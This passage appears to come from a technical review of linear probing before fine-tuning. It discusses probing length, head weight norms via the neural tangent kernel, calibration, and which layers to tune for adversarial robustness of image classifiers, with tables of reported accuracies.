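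Perturbing features while training the head raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.2 on DomainNet and 0.9 on Living-17. This takes less compute than perturbing pixels because no gradient has to pass through the backbone. But the head learns to tolerate small feature changes, while an attack on a standard backbone can cause large ones. Robust linear probing uses the pixel changes an attacker would make, so these results don't show that it would fail in the same way.

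### When to stop probing

Ren, Bae and colleagues, in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, asked how long the probing stage should last. Their analysis also assumes clean training. It starts from an approximation for how one training step changes the features $z_j$ of image $j$:

$$\Delta z_j \approx \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_{ji}\,W^\top (y_i - p_i)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $W^\top (y_i - p_i)$ is the product of the head's weights and the prediction error. The remaining factor, $K_{ji}$, is the backbone's neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a small training step on one image affects the features of another. When the features of two images depend on the same weights in similar ways, their kernel entry is large, so training on one image also changes the features of the other.

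Ren and colleagues call the prediction error the "energy" of the update, and the head's weights determine its direction. They derive a loose upper bound, proportional to the average error at the start of fine-tuning, on how far the features move on average. If the probe classifies every training image correctly with near certainty, almost no gradient reaches the backbone and the features barely change, which is good only if they already suit the task.

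To find a better stopping point, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned from heads probed for between 0 and 200 epochs and chose the length with the best validation accuracy after fine-tuning. These are some of their test accuracies with ResNet-50 backbones:

| Pretraining → new task | Probe's training accuracy | No probing | 200 epochs | Chosen length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without labels → flowers | 59.7 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
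| ImageNet with labels → flowers | 85.8 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10 → flowers | 7.0 | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
| ImageNet with labels → STL-10 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 75.2 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 87.7 |

The chosen probing length beat both extremes in all ten settings. However, the comparison favored it because it was the best of several attempts, and with ImageNet backbones its gain over the better extreme was usually under a point.

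The CIFAR-10 backbone on flowers is the most worrying case, because it scored 17 points lower after 200 epochs of probing than with no probing. The probe classified only 7% of its training images correctly, which left plenty of error, so too little energy can't explain the drop. More likely, the head fit unsuitable features and then pushed the backbone in unhelpful directions. Robust probing on a standard backbone also produces a head that fits its training task badly, so a long probe might be similarly risky there.

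Label smoothing gives more evidence that the direction in which features move matters. It lowers the correct class's target from 100% to, for example, 90% plus a small share given equally to every class. A head probed on smoothed labels stays less confident, which leaves some gradient for fine-tuning on the original labels. On STL-10, with a backbone pretrained on labelled ImageNet images, smoothing the labels only during probing increased the squared feature distance from 6.7 to 9.3 and validation accuracy from 97.6% to 97.9%. Smoothing them only during fine-tuning moved the features further, to 13.9, but accuracy fell to 97.0%. In that run, the gradient pointed the opposite way because fine-tuning had to make an already confident model less confident. The differences in accuracy are small, but a backbone pretrained without labels gave the same ordering.

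Ren and colleagues advise starting with a linear head, trying several probing lengths and comparing the fine-tuned models. They recommend stopping sooner if the probe quickly reaches 100% training accuracy. It is hard to tell exactly when to stop from the probe's accuracy, because the best probing length usually came before that accuracy levelled off. They suggest little or no probing when the features are far from what the task needs.

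The gradient is less likely to become too small in adversarial fine-tuning. The robust probe on the robust Swin still misclassified about half of the attacked test images on Caltech256 and Stanford Dogs, so a lack of energy is unlikely to explain why adversarial fine-tuning hardly changed the Stanford Dogs model. Hua and colleagues report no results for shorter probes, so the best probing length before adversarial fine-tuning is unknown. A test could use heads saved at several epochs of a single probing run, though each head would need its own fine-tuning run.

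### Prediction error and the size of the head

Longer probing usually reduces the prediction error, but it also makes the head's weights larger. Tomihari and Sato studied both effects in the language model RoBERTa, using clean text from 13 classification datasets. They split the neural tangent kernel for the class scores into two parts:

$$\Theta(x,x_i) = \underbrace{(z\cdot z_i + 1)\,I}_{\text{head}} \;+\; \underbrace{W K(x,x_i)\, W^\top}_{\text{backbone}}$$

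Here $z$ and $z_i$ are the features of the two texts, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The head part describes how scores change when only the head learns. The backbone part describes how scores change when the features change, and it contains the head's weights twice. If the errors stay the same, doubling those weights doubles the feature change from a training step and quadruples the resulting change in scores. The model can then reach the same change in scores while moving its features half as far.

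Probing makes the head's weights grow because cross-entropy loss falls as the model becomes more confident in the correct class. With two classes, if the correct class's logit is 2 higher than the other's, its probability is 88%. Doubling all the head's weights raises the difference to 4 and the probability to 98%, without changing the predicted class. Because the backbone is frozen, all of this added confidence has to come from the head.

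On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, probing increased the head's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) from 0.78 to 31.0. Ordinary fine-tuning left it almost unchanged at 0.78. On CB, a similar dataset, probing increased the norm from 0.95 to 24.8. The backbone part of the kernel grew about 520-fold on CB, roughly the square of the factor by which the norm grew. That part accounted for about 20% of the predicted change in scores before probing and nearly all of it afterwards.

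LP-FT can learn mainly through the backbone while changing the backbone's features less. In LoRA fine-tuning on RTE, the features moved by 10.6 when training started from a random head and by 4.6 when it started from a probed one. Tomihari and Sato also rescaled the heads before full fine-tuning. Larger head weights almost always led to smaller feature changes, and at the same norm a probed head changed the features less than a random one. Both the norm of the head and what it has learned therefore affect how far the features move.

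Large weights can also make a model overconfident. On RTE, the average calibration error was similar for full fine-tuning (21.2%) and LP-FT (21.7%), but the largest error in any confidence range was 53.1% for full fine-tuning and 64.0% for LP-FT. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant fitted on validation data, reduced LP-FT's average error to 5.5% and its largest error to 13.9%.

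The benefit of a large head depends on errors being small when fine-tuning starts, but an attack on a standard backbone can make them large again. The kernel analysis is also less reliable under attack because it treats fine-tuning as one epoch with a fixed kernel and fixed inputs, while adversarial training creates new inputs as the weights change.

### Which layers to change

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) measured robustness repeatedly during clean fine-tuning instead of only at the end. For a standard ViT on Caltech256, robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 1/255 rose to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to about 90%. The paper suggests that the model first adapts its pretrained features and later picks up details that predict the label but are easy to attack.

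The clean phase of a gradual schedule doesn't necessarily have to end at the peak, because adversarial training can restore robustness that clean training has removed. This happened in Ngnawé and colleagues' runs on the cars dataset.

To compare methods, Li and colleagues kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both clean and robust accuracy, then calculated the area under the curve through them. A larger area means a better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

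| Trainable part | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biases | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter (compressed adapters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| IA3 (scaling factors) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapters | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Whole network | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
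| Head only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that bias tuning suits simple tasks and that updates around the attention layers suit complex ones. Their numbers support this only weakly. Bias tuning was best or within 0.01 of the best on every dataset. Compacter and ordinary adapters had the same listed locations in the network, yet scored 0.34 and 0.21 on Caltech256, so location can't explain that gap. (The paper puts Compacter 57.5% above average on Caltech256, but the table gives 24%. The 57.5% belongs to Stanford Dogs.)

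The ranking changes when the model has to learn robustness from attacks. In Hua and colleagues' adversarial runs with standard ImageNet backbones, full fine-tuning gave the highest robust accuracy, and bias tuning was far behind. Small updates best preserve a little robustness in clean training, but they are often too limited to create much more.

In a robust backbone, by contrast, some weights may need protection. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) measures how much the adversarial loss can rise when one module's weights change within a set limit. It finds that some modules in adversarially trained models can change with negligible loss of robustness, and proposes using their spare capacity to improve generalisation. A similar test could help choose which parts of a robust backbone to train after probing, instead of freezing or training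 all of it.
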